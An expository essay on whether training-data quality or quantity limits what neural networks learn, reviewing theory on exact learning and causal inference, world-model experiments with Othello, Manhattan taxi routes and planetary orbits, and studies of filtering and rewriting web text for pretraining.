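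The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. If each number has 50 bits and the examples are random, this happens about once in 2^50 (roughly 10^15) examples. A million examples have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including an equal pair. Until an equal pair appears, both rules fit the data equally well, so no learner can tell which one produced it. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 2^49 examples, any learner will fail on at least one of the two rules with a probability of at least a quarter.

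By the statistical standard, the problem is easy. For linear rules on inputs of d bits, on the order of d² examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The two numbers together have 100 bits, so an error of 1% takes around 10,000 examples. Even a learner that learns the wrong rule will be wrong on only one random pair in 10^15. But equal numbers may be much more common in use than in random data. For example, a tax rule may treat an income of exactly £50,000 differently from one of £50,001, and incomes are often round numbers.

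György and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that an ordinary network trained by gradient descent can't favour the correct rule from the outset. Such a network treats yes and no alike and has no preference for one input position over another. Swapping the left and right numbers in "at least as large", and then swapping yes and no, gives "strictly larger". The network has no preference between the original and swapped versions, so it can't favour either rule until it sees an example that separates them. The theorem gives a similar result for transformers. The network needs this example because it lacks a suitable inductive bias. A learner built to return the rule "at least as large" whatever the data would need no examples, but it would be useless for anything else.

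Well-chosen data can replace an enormous amount of random data. A teacher who knows that only these two rules are possible needs to show only one pair of equal numbers. György and colleagues prove that if any linear rule is possible, a maximum-margin learner needs at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, which is 202 for two 50-bit numbers. This kind of learner picks the boundary that separates the yes and no examples and is farthest from the nearest example on either side. A few carefully placed examples can therefore force it to choose exactly the right boundary.

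This is an unusually clear case in which the choice of data matters far more than the amount. But the 202 examples suit that particular learner. György and colleagues expect an ordinary neural network to do very poorly with them, though they didn't test this. They add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and that calculating the smallest one may be infeasible. So this case supports the data claim only in part, because how good a dataset is depends on what learns from it.

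The standard training method, gradient descent, causes further difficulties. When György and colleagues simulated it on a small teaching set that determined the right rule, it took an extremely long time to reach that rule. When they drew examples at random from the borderline cases that fix the maximum-margin boundary, the number of examples they needed still grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. They also cite Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer whose weights solved a logical problem exactly and found that further next-token training on examples of that problem could destroy the exact solution.

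Showing the steps helps with this problem too, but doesn't fully solve it. György and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic puzzles, such as working out that "grumpy" is true from the fact "frail" and the rule "if frail then grumpy". When the training text spelled out each deduction, the model scored 100%, to the nearest tenth of a percent, on new puzzles from the same source and 99.9% on puzzles generated in a different way. When trained only on final answers, it did much worse on both. Even the higher scores fall short of exact learning, which allows no errors.

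People would fail this standard too. They make arithmetic mistakes and accept invalid arguments, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. György and colleagues avoid claiming that human minds reason exactly, and defend exactness as an engineering goal. They worry that even very rare mistakes will be unacceptable once societies let these systems act more independently. That is a good reason to want exactness, but it doesn't support their subtitle's suggestion that a system without it can't be generally intelligent. They also acknowledge that present methods might gradually remove mistakes until systems are logically coherent for all practical purposes.

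People who need to be certain check their work with written calculations, computers and other people, and learning systems can do something similar. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, searches for proofs in a formal language, and a program checks every step. A poor guess by the network can slow down the search, but it can't lead to an invalid proof. A language model that can run a program also doesn't need to learn to compare 50-bit numbers exactly.

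But something still has to translate the question into a form the program can use. György and colleagues cite a system from 2025 that translated mathematical statements correctly 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar kinds. If a model translates "at least" as "more than", a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tools greatly reduce the number of steps a learner has to get exactly right, but the learner still has to understand what someone wants, which is hard for people too and often has no exact standard.

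### Better prediction without reasoning

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis often point out that prediction error falls steadily as models get larger and learn from more text. They expect that a model will eventually have to reason to keep improving, as in the example of the bat farmer's illness. Sceptics answer that prediction can improve without any reasoning. A program could, for example, store all its training text and, when given a passage, look up which word most often came next. With unlimited text and storage, its predictions would become as good as predictions can be, even though it would only be looking things up.

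This shows that improvement in the limit proves very little, but no such program could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible passages of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table would lack most passages of that length or longer. A useful predictor therefore has to respond sensibly to text it has never seen, and the disagreement is about how it does that.

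A more plausible alternative to reasoning is a vast collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. A random forest, a much older kind of learning system, works roughly this way. It combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. It also improves with more data, but few people expect a large enough one to become generally intelligent. A language model may be a far better collection of heuristics. If so, its error would fall smoothly as it picked up more of them, but it might still fail on problems that none of them fit.

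Computer chess is a good precedent for this worry. Machines beat the best players by searching through huge numbers of moves and scoring positions with fairly simple rules, although many people had thought they would need abstract strategic ideas. A high score on a task therefore doesn't show that a system does the task the way people expected.

But some tasks have too many cases for simple heuristics to cover. Guerzhoy gives the example of an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. It can't add two arbitrary integers, because they may be longer than that span. A network with a limited number of parameters can cover far more sums by learning a procedure for addition than by storing answers. Finding the procedure can therefore improve its performance in training, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it.

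Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that GPT-2, and any other model trained purely on text, could not complete "Three plus five equals". Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-3's later success may count against this claim. But that success is weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned to add, since there are only 100 sums of two single digits and all of them are easy to memorise. Longer sums would be a better test.

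The argument also doesn't explain why a large enough collection of heuristics could not be intelligent. Human thinking may be such a collection. People navigate three dimensions easily but would struggle in ten, which suggests that their sense of direction depends on heuristics suited to the world they live in. If this counts as understanding space in people, it is hard to see why a similar collection in a machine would not. A sceptic can reply that people extend their heuristics to new situations after much less experience than machines need, but this claim about generalisation needs its own evidence.

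Prediction error can't provide that evidence, because it is an average over mostly familiar text. In practice, a proof checker can make the distinction less important. If a model suggests steps by intuition and a checker rejects the invalid ones, the resulting proof is valid however the model came up with it. The model still has to suggest good enough steps, because a blind search through all possible proofs would take far too long.

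### Learning about causes from observation

The causal objection differs from the others because it concerns questions that no amount of a certain kind of data can answer. Suppose that a survey of 1,000 adults gives these results:

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 400 | 100 |
| Don't exercise | 100 | 400 |

One explanation is that exercise improves sleep, raising the chance of sleeping well from 20% to 80%. Another is that people who sleep well have more energy and so are more likely to exercise, while exercise does nothing for sleep. Both fit the table perfectly. But if all 1,000 people exercised, 800 would sleep well on the first explanation and only 500 on the second. Surveying a million more people in the same way would not help, because both explanations predict the same proportions. Choosing between them from such surveys alone is therefore impossible, whereas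 learning to compare 50-bit numbers from random examples is extremely slow. Brcic and Yampolskiy include such limits on causal discovery among cases where different underlying structures produce indistinguishable data.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, made a broader argument in 2018. As Guerzhoy summarises it, intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, which systems of this kind can't do. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about what these systems can learn from data, because Pearl doesn't argue that a network can't represent causes and effects. Guerzhoy interprets LeCun's argument that language models lack world models in the same way. He thinks surprisingly many sceptical arguments depend on whether a system can learn something from a feasible amount of data.

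The obvious reply is that, besides passive observations, text includes reports of clinical trials, laboratory experiments, repairs and failed recipes, in which people changed something and wrote down what happened. Suppose that researchers choose 100 adults at random, get them to exercise, and report that about 80 sleep well. This result strongly favours the first explanation over the second, which predicts about 50. A model that reads the report gets the result and the information that the researchers chose who would exercise, even though it did not carry out the experiment itself.

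People also learn most of what they know about causes from other people's experiments. Few have tested for themselves whether smoking causes cancer or whether a vaccine prevents measles. If learning this way could not lead to causal knowledge, most human causal knowledge would be in doubt too. But people also run their own experiments from infancy, whereas a model in pretraining can't choose what to try next. It depends on what other people have tested and written down, and text contains many false causal claims.

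A model that acts can make up for some of this. When it changes one line of a program, runs the program again and gets a different result, it has carried out an intervention. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives models a lot of such experience, mainly in computing and mathematics. It is much harder to get in medicine or economics, where experiments are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. A proof checker can't replace those experiments, because it can confirm what follows from a causal assumption but not whether the assumption is true. Both a model and a human scientist would need trial results to find out whether a new drug works.

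## Laboratory tests for rules and shortcuts

Proofs can show that a network could learn a rule, or that some kinds of data would never reveal it, but they seldom show what networks learn in practice. To find out, researchers build small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They train a network on sequences from one of these worlds, then test it on cases where the rule and a likely shortcut give different answers. Outsiders can't do this properly with a commercial language model, because they don't know what text it learned from.

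Some of these tests measure only the network's output. Others use a probe, a small separate model that predicts a fact about the world from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not be using it. To check, researchers alter the activity and see whether the output changes to match.

### The Othello networks

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each player places discs to enclose lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game's record lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so anyone working out which moves are legal must track the colour changes.

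Kenneth Li and others trained a network to continue such records, and reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that its internal activity represented the current board. They also found that this representation affected the moves the network predicted. According to a follow-up by Neel Nanda and two colleagues, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 moves, and nobody gave it the rules. Its training games were made up of random legal moves, so predicting them required learning which moves were legal but did not require good strategy.

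Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the result with other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models.

However, a probe's result can depend on how researchers describe the board. Nanda and his colleagues got different results when they relabelled the discs according to whose turn it was. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how a network learns a new task. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers for other games. Different orders of play can lead to the same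 board, and a network that bases its answers on the board should give it the same label each time. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, so training on the games had not made the network more likely to label identical boards the same way.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next, since that is all they need to predict. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. However, their results also show that training taught the networks something about the board. On a new task of predicting which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Disc counts depend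 on the whole board, so the trained network must have kept a good deal of reusable information.

### The taxi network's map of Manhattan

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

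They built a more realistic test from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The first set of routes followed the shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second used shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks. For each set, they trained one transformer with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and kept the better one.

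All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The researchers then checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. They also forced some detours by replacing the network's predicted turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

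| Training routes | Tokens in training | Same continuations accepted | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% of turns forced | Valid trips, 75% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 10% | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 1.7 billion | 5% | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-path sequences average about 41 tokens, or roughly 38 turns. If 1% of turns are forced, about a third of trips of that length will contain a detour. The fall from 99% to 66% is about what we would expect if a single detour usually ruined the trip. This network had learned to follow efficient routes but could hardly ever recover after leaving one.

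The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the trips produced by the random-walk network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct trips at the same rate as the network's and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone could not explain the flaws in the network's map. The researchers also ran the same tests on two Othello networks. The one trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

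Transformer describes the impossible map as the network's internal representation of the city, but the researchers drew it from the network's output. That output could contain impossible directions even if the internal map were correct, just as a driver with a perfect map will give impossible directions if she sometimes forgets where she is.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found something like this. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at another intersection next to its destination. In 200 sampled cases, the network chose the right final turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection. The network also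 represented the streets, though less clearly. For 77% of streets, inserting an intersection and a turn into the activity strengthened the signal for the correct next intersection more than for any other.

The network also represented the direction of the taxi's destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

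The errors came from the way the network stored its map. It represented each intersection as a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, but packed thousands of these directions into a small part of that space, so many overlapped. The signal for the taxi's true position was usually strong enough to stand out. When it weakened, a different intersection could become more active, and the network might choose a turn that was legal there but not at the true position. Most of these mix-ups did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions.

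The tests made such failures more likely because they put the taxi in situations that were rare in training. Training trips began about nine moves from the destination, while trips in the map-drawing test typically began 32 moves away. In that test, 5.4% of positions were at least 60 moves into a trip with at least 20 left, compared with 0.1% in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

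This overturns the most striking interpretation of the 2024 study, that the random-walk network had an incoherent map. Even with help, though, the network still failed on more than a quarter of detours. The 2024 study also defined success by behaviour, counting a network as having recovered the map only if it accepts all valid routes and no others. The network still fails this standard, which resembles that of exact learning. But if a network loses track of its position on long trips, adding more long trips to the training data may help, whereas a network with no map would need to learn one.

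### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's also gives the strength of the sun's pull on it. Vafa and colleagues used this difference to test whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

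They then fine-tuned it to predict forces. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, it learned from 9,000 simulated one-planet systems. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples, and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

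Two papers from February 2026 dispute what this shows. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment and applied a simple linear probe to the network before fine-tuning. The probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values in unfamiliar solar systems. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at 0.05. Information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star had faded from the deeper layers, while information about mass remained.

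They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, though the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, where all the planets orbit one sun. It fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew those systems from the same varied distribution as the pretraining data.

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can err in the opposite direction, making a network that has learned little look competent. On simulations of exploding stars, several networks had failed to learn the dynamics, and the probe's correlation with the true energy was only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable test of what a network has already learned. But the probe's correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network learned Newton's law. The formula they extracted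 adds a leftover term for mass and distance to a 1/r² term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. A probe also can't show that the network would use the force when it learns something new, which the 2025 study was designed to test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and trace the failure to its design. It read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no initial indication that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It had to learn the order of the tokens from data, and did so only roughly. In small experiments on waves, the remaining error in this learned ordering followed the formula

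error ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the vocabulary requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

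The network's view of the past then determined which law it learned. When it could see 100 previous positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, the force became almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so. The reason is that, over a short time step, Newton's laws give the next position as roughly

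next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The network needs only two positions for this calculation if it works out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a long record of positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

The network that received more past positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's method was therefore the better solution to the training task, and it fails only on questions about forces. More data of the same kind would do little to shift the network to Newton's method. Liu and colleagues got Newton's force by restricting the network's input, and they knew which restriction to impose because they already knew the law. Their planets also all orbited the same central mass, so the experiment doesn't show that the network learned how force depends on mass.

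### Reasoning and recombination

The experiments with orbits and streets test whether a network has learned the structure of a world, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks concerned the structure of thought. Anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that minds have this property, called systematicity, and that neural networks can't achieve it. Researchers today often call the corresponding ability in a network compositional generalisation.

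A learner that relies on a shortcut may seem to reason until it is tested on data that differs from its training data. Suppose that, in a set of logic puzzles, the answer is more often "true" when a puzzle has more rules. A network that counts the rules will do well on new puzzles from the same set without making any deductions. It will do no better than chance on puzzles where the number of rules is unrelated to the answer.

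Zhang and others found this pattern in 2023, according to György and colleagues. They trained transformers on simple reasoning problems until the models were perfect on new examples from the training distribution. On examples from other distributions, which nobody had designed to be difficult, the same models did no better than chance. The architecture could represent the correct method, so they failed because training had not found it. In another 2023 study, transformers that learned to imitate simple machines with a fixed number of states were also nearly perfect on familiar distributions and unreliable on others. Researchers have used special techniques to make transformers much better at adding and multiplying, but never got them to work perfectly on numbers longer than those in training.

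These results show that training on final answers can produce a shortcut even when the network could represent the rule, which is a weaker claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. The transformer that György and colleagues trained on written-out deductions also did well on puzzles generated in a different way, which is hard to explain if networks can only learn shortcuts. But those puzzles used the same sort of facts and rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the network could combine its deductions with skills it had learned separately.

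### What made the rules appear

The street-map networks give the best evidence that variety matters. Beckmann and colleagues applied their probes to all three and could reliably locate the taxi at 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but at only 17% in the one trained on altered distances and 13% in the one trained on shortest paths. So the random-walk network has a good map after all, while the other two seem to lack one. A shortest path never doubles back or detours down a side street, and a network can predict it well without learning what lies on either side. Random walks include such detours, so they show how the streets connect.

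The comparison is weakened by the size of the random-walk data, which contained 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path data. But quantity is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The altered-distance data had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path data, and the network trained on it was also larger, yet the share of reliably located intersections rose only from 13% to 17%. A cleaner experiment would train identical networks on equal amounts of each kind of route.

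Longer training also helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on random walks first developed representations of legal turns and the direction of the destination. It initially grouped intersections with the same legal turns, then gradually learned to tell them apart, and its performance on long trips and detours improved as it did. If researchers had stopped training early, they would have found a network that made legal turns without representing its exact location. The Othello networks that confused boards with the same legal moves may be at a similar stage, though nobody has shown that more training would change them.

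The training objective and the architecture mattered as well as the data. Beckmann and colleagues studied a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Their probe identified the correct next intersection for 95% of the moves tested, compared with 82% for a network of the same size trained on the same kind of routes to predict only the next turn. Vafa and colleagues compared architectures in a simple world where an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. All the networks they trained made only legal moves, but in the test with random labels, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike, while an older design called an LSTM scored 0.78. An LSTM updates a running summary after each token, which suits a world where only the current position matters. These results count against Betker's claim that the dataset alone determines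 a model's behaviour, although he was describing models with enough parameters and training time to converge.

### From small networks to large ones

These networks were trained only on moves, turns or coordinates, while a large language model is also trained on written explanations. Its training data includes Newton's law in thousands of textbooks, so it doesn't need to discover the law from the positions of planets, just as most people learn the law without discovering it themselves. The orbit experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a network could discover an unknown law than about whether a language model can know a familiar one.

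But a model that can state a law doesn't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise a familiar law in unlabelled data. Most of the predictions were poor. The researchers tried only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

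The 2024 street-map study included a similar check on language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Here too, testing only the usual question would have missed these mistakes. GPT-4 is now an old model. We also can't tell from this test whether it lacked a rule or, like the taxi network, had one that it failed to apply, because nobody outside OpenAI knows its training data.

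Even in Manhattan, a larger network doesn't always navigate better. A random-walk network with less than a quarter as many dimensions for its internal activity had a slightly less usable map by some of Beckmann and colleagues' measures, yet it completed 78% of trips with detours, compared with 63% for the larger one. The smaller network also lost its place about a third as often. Manhattan has a fixed number of intersections, and each turn always leads to the same place. Most tasks that people do take place in a more complicated world, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a network would need there.

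## Experiments that change only the training data

The Manhattan results suggested that networks learn a map better from varied routes than from efficient ones, but the datasets also differed greatly in size. Researchers who study language models can often make a fairer comparison by training copies of the same network with the same amount of computation and changing only the text. This is the most direct test of the claim that data is the main bottleneck.

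### The parts of quality

Researchers can measure different parts of data quality by checking a sample of text for errors, compressing it to see how repetitive it is (repetitive text shrinks more), or having a language model grade how educational it is. A text can score well on one measure and badly on another, for example if it is free of errors but very repetitive.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, proposed a way to combine these parts. They define a dataset's deficiency, Δ, as a weighted sum of its noise, gaps in coverage, repetition and machine-written text. Its quality is then

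Q = e^(−Δ)

A dataset with no deficiency has a quality of 1, and one with a deficiency of 0.7 has a quality of about 0.5. The formula doesn't specify the weights, so developers would have to choose them by judgement or by running small experiments first.

### What noise costs

In their own experiments, Subramanyam and colleagues varied only the noise. They added Q to a scaling law, which is a formula for predicting how well a model will do from its size and its data:

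L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

L is the average next-token penalty on unseen text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to results from many training runs.

They trained a small transformer on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text, at seven levels of quality. To lower the quality to 0.75, for example, they took a quarter of the text samples and replaced half the tokens in each with random ones. They ran every combination three times. The size of the model never changed, so the results test only the part of the formula that concerns data. The average penalties at the two extremes of quality were:

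| Training tokens | All samples clean | Half the samples noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 |

The best fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Suppose a developer has 1 billion clean tokens and wants to know how much half-noisy text would lead to the same penalty. Halving Q divides Q^γ by 2^0.401, so D^β must grow by the same factor, and D itself must grow by

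2^(0.401/0.396) ≈ 2.02

She would need about 2.02 billion tokens, about 1.01 billion of them in clean samples. The noisy samples therefore add practically nothing useful, even though half their tokens are intact. Because γ is less than 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate noise better than simple theories predict. But the amount of usable data depends on γ divided by β, which is almost exactly 1 here. Their conclusion fits their other task, English-to-German translation, better. In that task, half-noisy data needed only about 1.6 times as many examples to make up for the noise.

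Quantity made more difference than cleanliness in these runs. Cleaning the half-noisy billion-token dataset lowered the penalty from 3.95 to 3.82, while collecting ten times as much half-noisy text lowered it to 3.67. The benefit of cleaning also fell as the dataset grew, from 0.30 to 0.09. The formula predicts 0.05, so it underestimates the harm from noise at 10 billion tokens and may be further off for the trillions of tokens that commercial models learn from.

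Random noise is also a poor stand-in for bad teaching. Random tokens don't point consistently to any wrong rule, whereas a bad textbook may repeat the same mistake in every chapter. A textbook that gives correct answers but leaves out the working would score a perfect 1 if only noise counted, yet Malach's theorem and the logic-puzzle experiments both suggest that missing steps can matter enormously.

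### Choosing text from the web

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers discard much of it. Two projects from 2024 strongly influenced how they choose what to keep. DataComp-LM assembled 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept about 1% of them. It made the final selection with a simple classifier, trained to distinguish ordinary web text from popular answers on a Reddit forum for plain explanations and from examples of a chatbot following instructions. FineWeb-Edu used a language model to grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the grades.

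Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured how much such choices matter. They trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Models averaged 8.83 when trained on text with the two lowest educational grades, 11.82 on text with the two highest, and 13.77 on DataComp-LM's selection. All these scores are low because the models were small and the training was short, but the differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

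Educational text also helped in German. *From Data to Device* (2026) trained six 2.7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and found that text with higher educational scores made training more efficient. Simple rules, such as searching pages for unwanted patterns and terms, had already produced a considerable improvement.

In French, the effect of filtering depended on the filter. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, built a filter without any French examples of good writing. They trained a classifier on English examples, using a multilingual network that gives similar numerical representations to texts with similar meanings, so the classifier could also score French pages. With DataComp-LM's examples of good text, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of a French web collection raised a model's average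 score on six tests of science and common sense from 48.4% to 50.4%. In a second collection, which already had stricter basic filters, the average rose from 51.6% to 54.2%.

When they trained the classifier on FineWeb-Edu's grades instead, the French model did no better than with unfiltered text. Seto and colleagues suggest that they set the passing grade too low, or that their simple classifier could not recognise textbook-like writing. Educational text may still help in French, since training on a French translation of FineWeb-Edu's English text gave an average of 54.3%, slightly above the best filter, although the tests were also translated from English. How useful a dataset is can also depend on the test. On Chinese exam questions, educational text collected in Chinese worked better than translated English text, apparently because it covered more of the relevant subjects.

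Longer training reduced some of the gains. English models trained on a mixture of good and poor text were 2 to 2.5 percentage points behind those trained only on good text after 30,000 steps, but less than 1 point behind after 200,000. Models trained entirely on poor text remained well behind.

### What the filters select

A filter may raise test scores because it selects text that resembles the tests. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* by training 350-million-parameter models on text selected by increasingly strict filters. Stricter filters generally improved scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filters worked by finding text similar to their high-quality examples, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting those examples. But it often made them worse, and some did worse than a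 model trained on unfiltered text.

This happens because the classifier ranks pages by comparing how common each kind of page is among the high-quality examples with how common it is on the web. Suppose that long explanations make up 20% of the examples and 10% of the web, while quiz questions make up 1% of the examples and 0.01% of the web. The ratio is 2 for explanations and 100 for quiz questions, so a strict filter will select the quiz questions even though they are rare among the examples. In effect, the filter favors pages that are unlike the rest of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, for most sets of examples, such pages are also closer to the tests. The filter that used ARC-Easy's own questions as its examples raised ARC-Easy scores the most.

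They propose a stricter standard for quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict even the messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. Mixtures of clean and deliberately damaged documents met the standard, but the classifiers' selections did not. The classifiers seem to respond mostly to style and subject.

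Some web pages also contain the test questions themselves. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, researchers hid test questions in a large collection of documents and ran four quality classifiers over it. DataComp-LM's classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times more common in the training text.

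The gains from filtering may still be real, since a page that resembles a school science test may well teach a model school science. But the tests and the filters reflect similar standards for good text, so a higher score is weaker evidence of general improvement than it first appears.

### Rewriting web pages

Instead of searching for good text, a developer can have a language model write it. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small model for writing computer programs, partly on textbook-style material that another language model had produced. They argued that clear, educational text could make up for a lack of size. Niklaus and colleagues tested a related method more systematically, in which a language model rewrites existing web pages. In their main comparison, half of each model's training text consisted of FineWeb pages with high educational grades, and the other half consisted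 of rewritten versions of such pages. The prompt determined the style of the rewriting:

| Style of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| Encyclopedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
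| No rewriting | 11.82 |

Even a Wikipedia-style paraphrase was better than the original pages alone, though not as good as DataComp-LM's selection. The formats that broke the material into questions, steps or tables did best.

A larger rewriting model didn't reliably help. With the mathematical prompt, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 15.31 and the 27-billion-parameter version gave 14.76. The benefit therefore can't come mainly from the greater knowledge of a very large model. But even the small rewriting models had learned from far more text than the student models were trained on, and may have passed on some of what they learned.

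Niklaus and colleagues also rewrote pages with the lowest educational grades as tutorials. Mixing these tutorials with high-grade originals gave an average of 12.99, better than high-grade originals alone, while mixing them with low-grade originals gave only 9.63. Rewriting can increase the supply of useful text, but it works much better when the mixture includes some good human writing.

Their comparison of rewriting models also suggests that variety matters. Qwen3 and SmolLM2, both with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote pages as mathematical problems. Every Qwen3 output in a sample of 1,000 had a clearly marked problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Yet across the four new formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen3's. In a larger sample of 10,000, Qwen3 started 7,619 outputs with the same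 word, "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues think the models soon had little new to learn from the uniform text. However, SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

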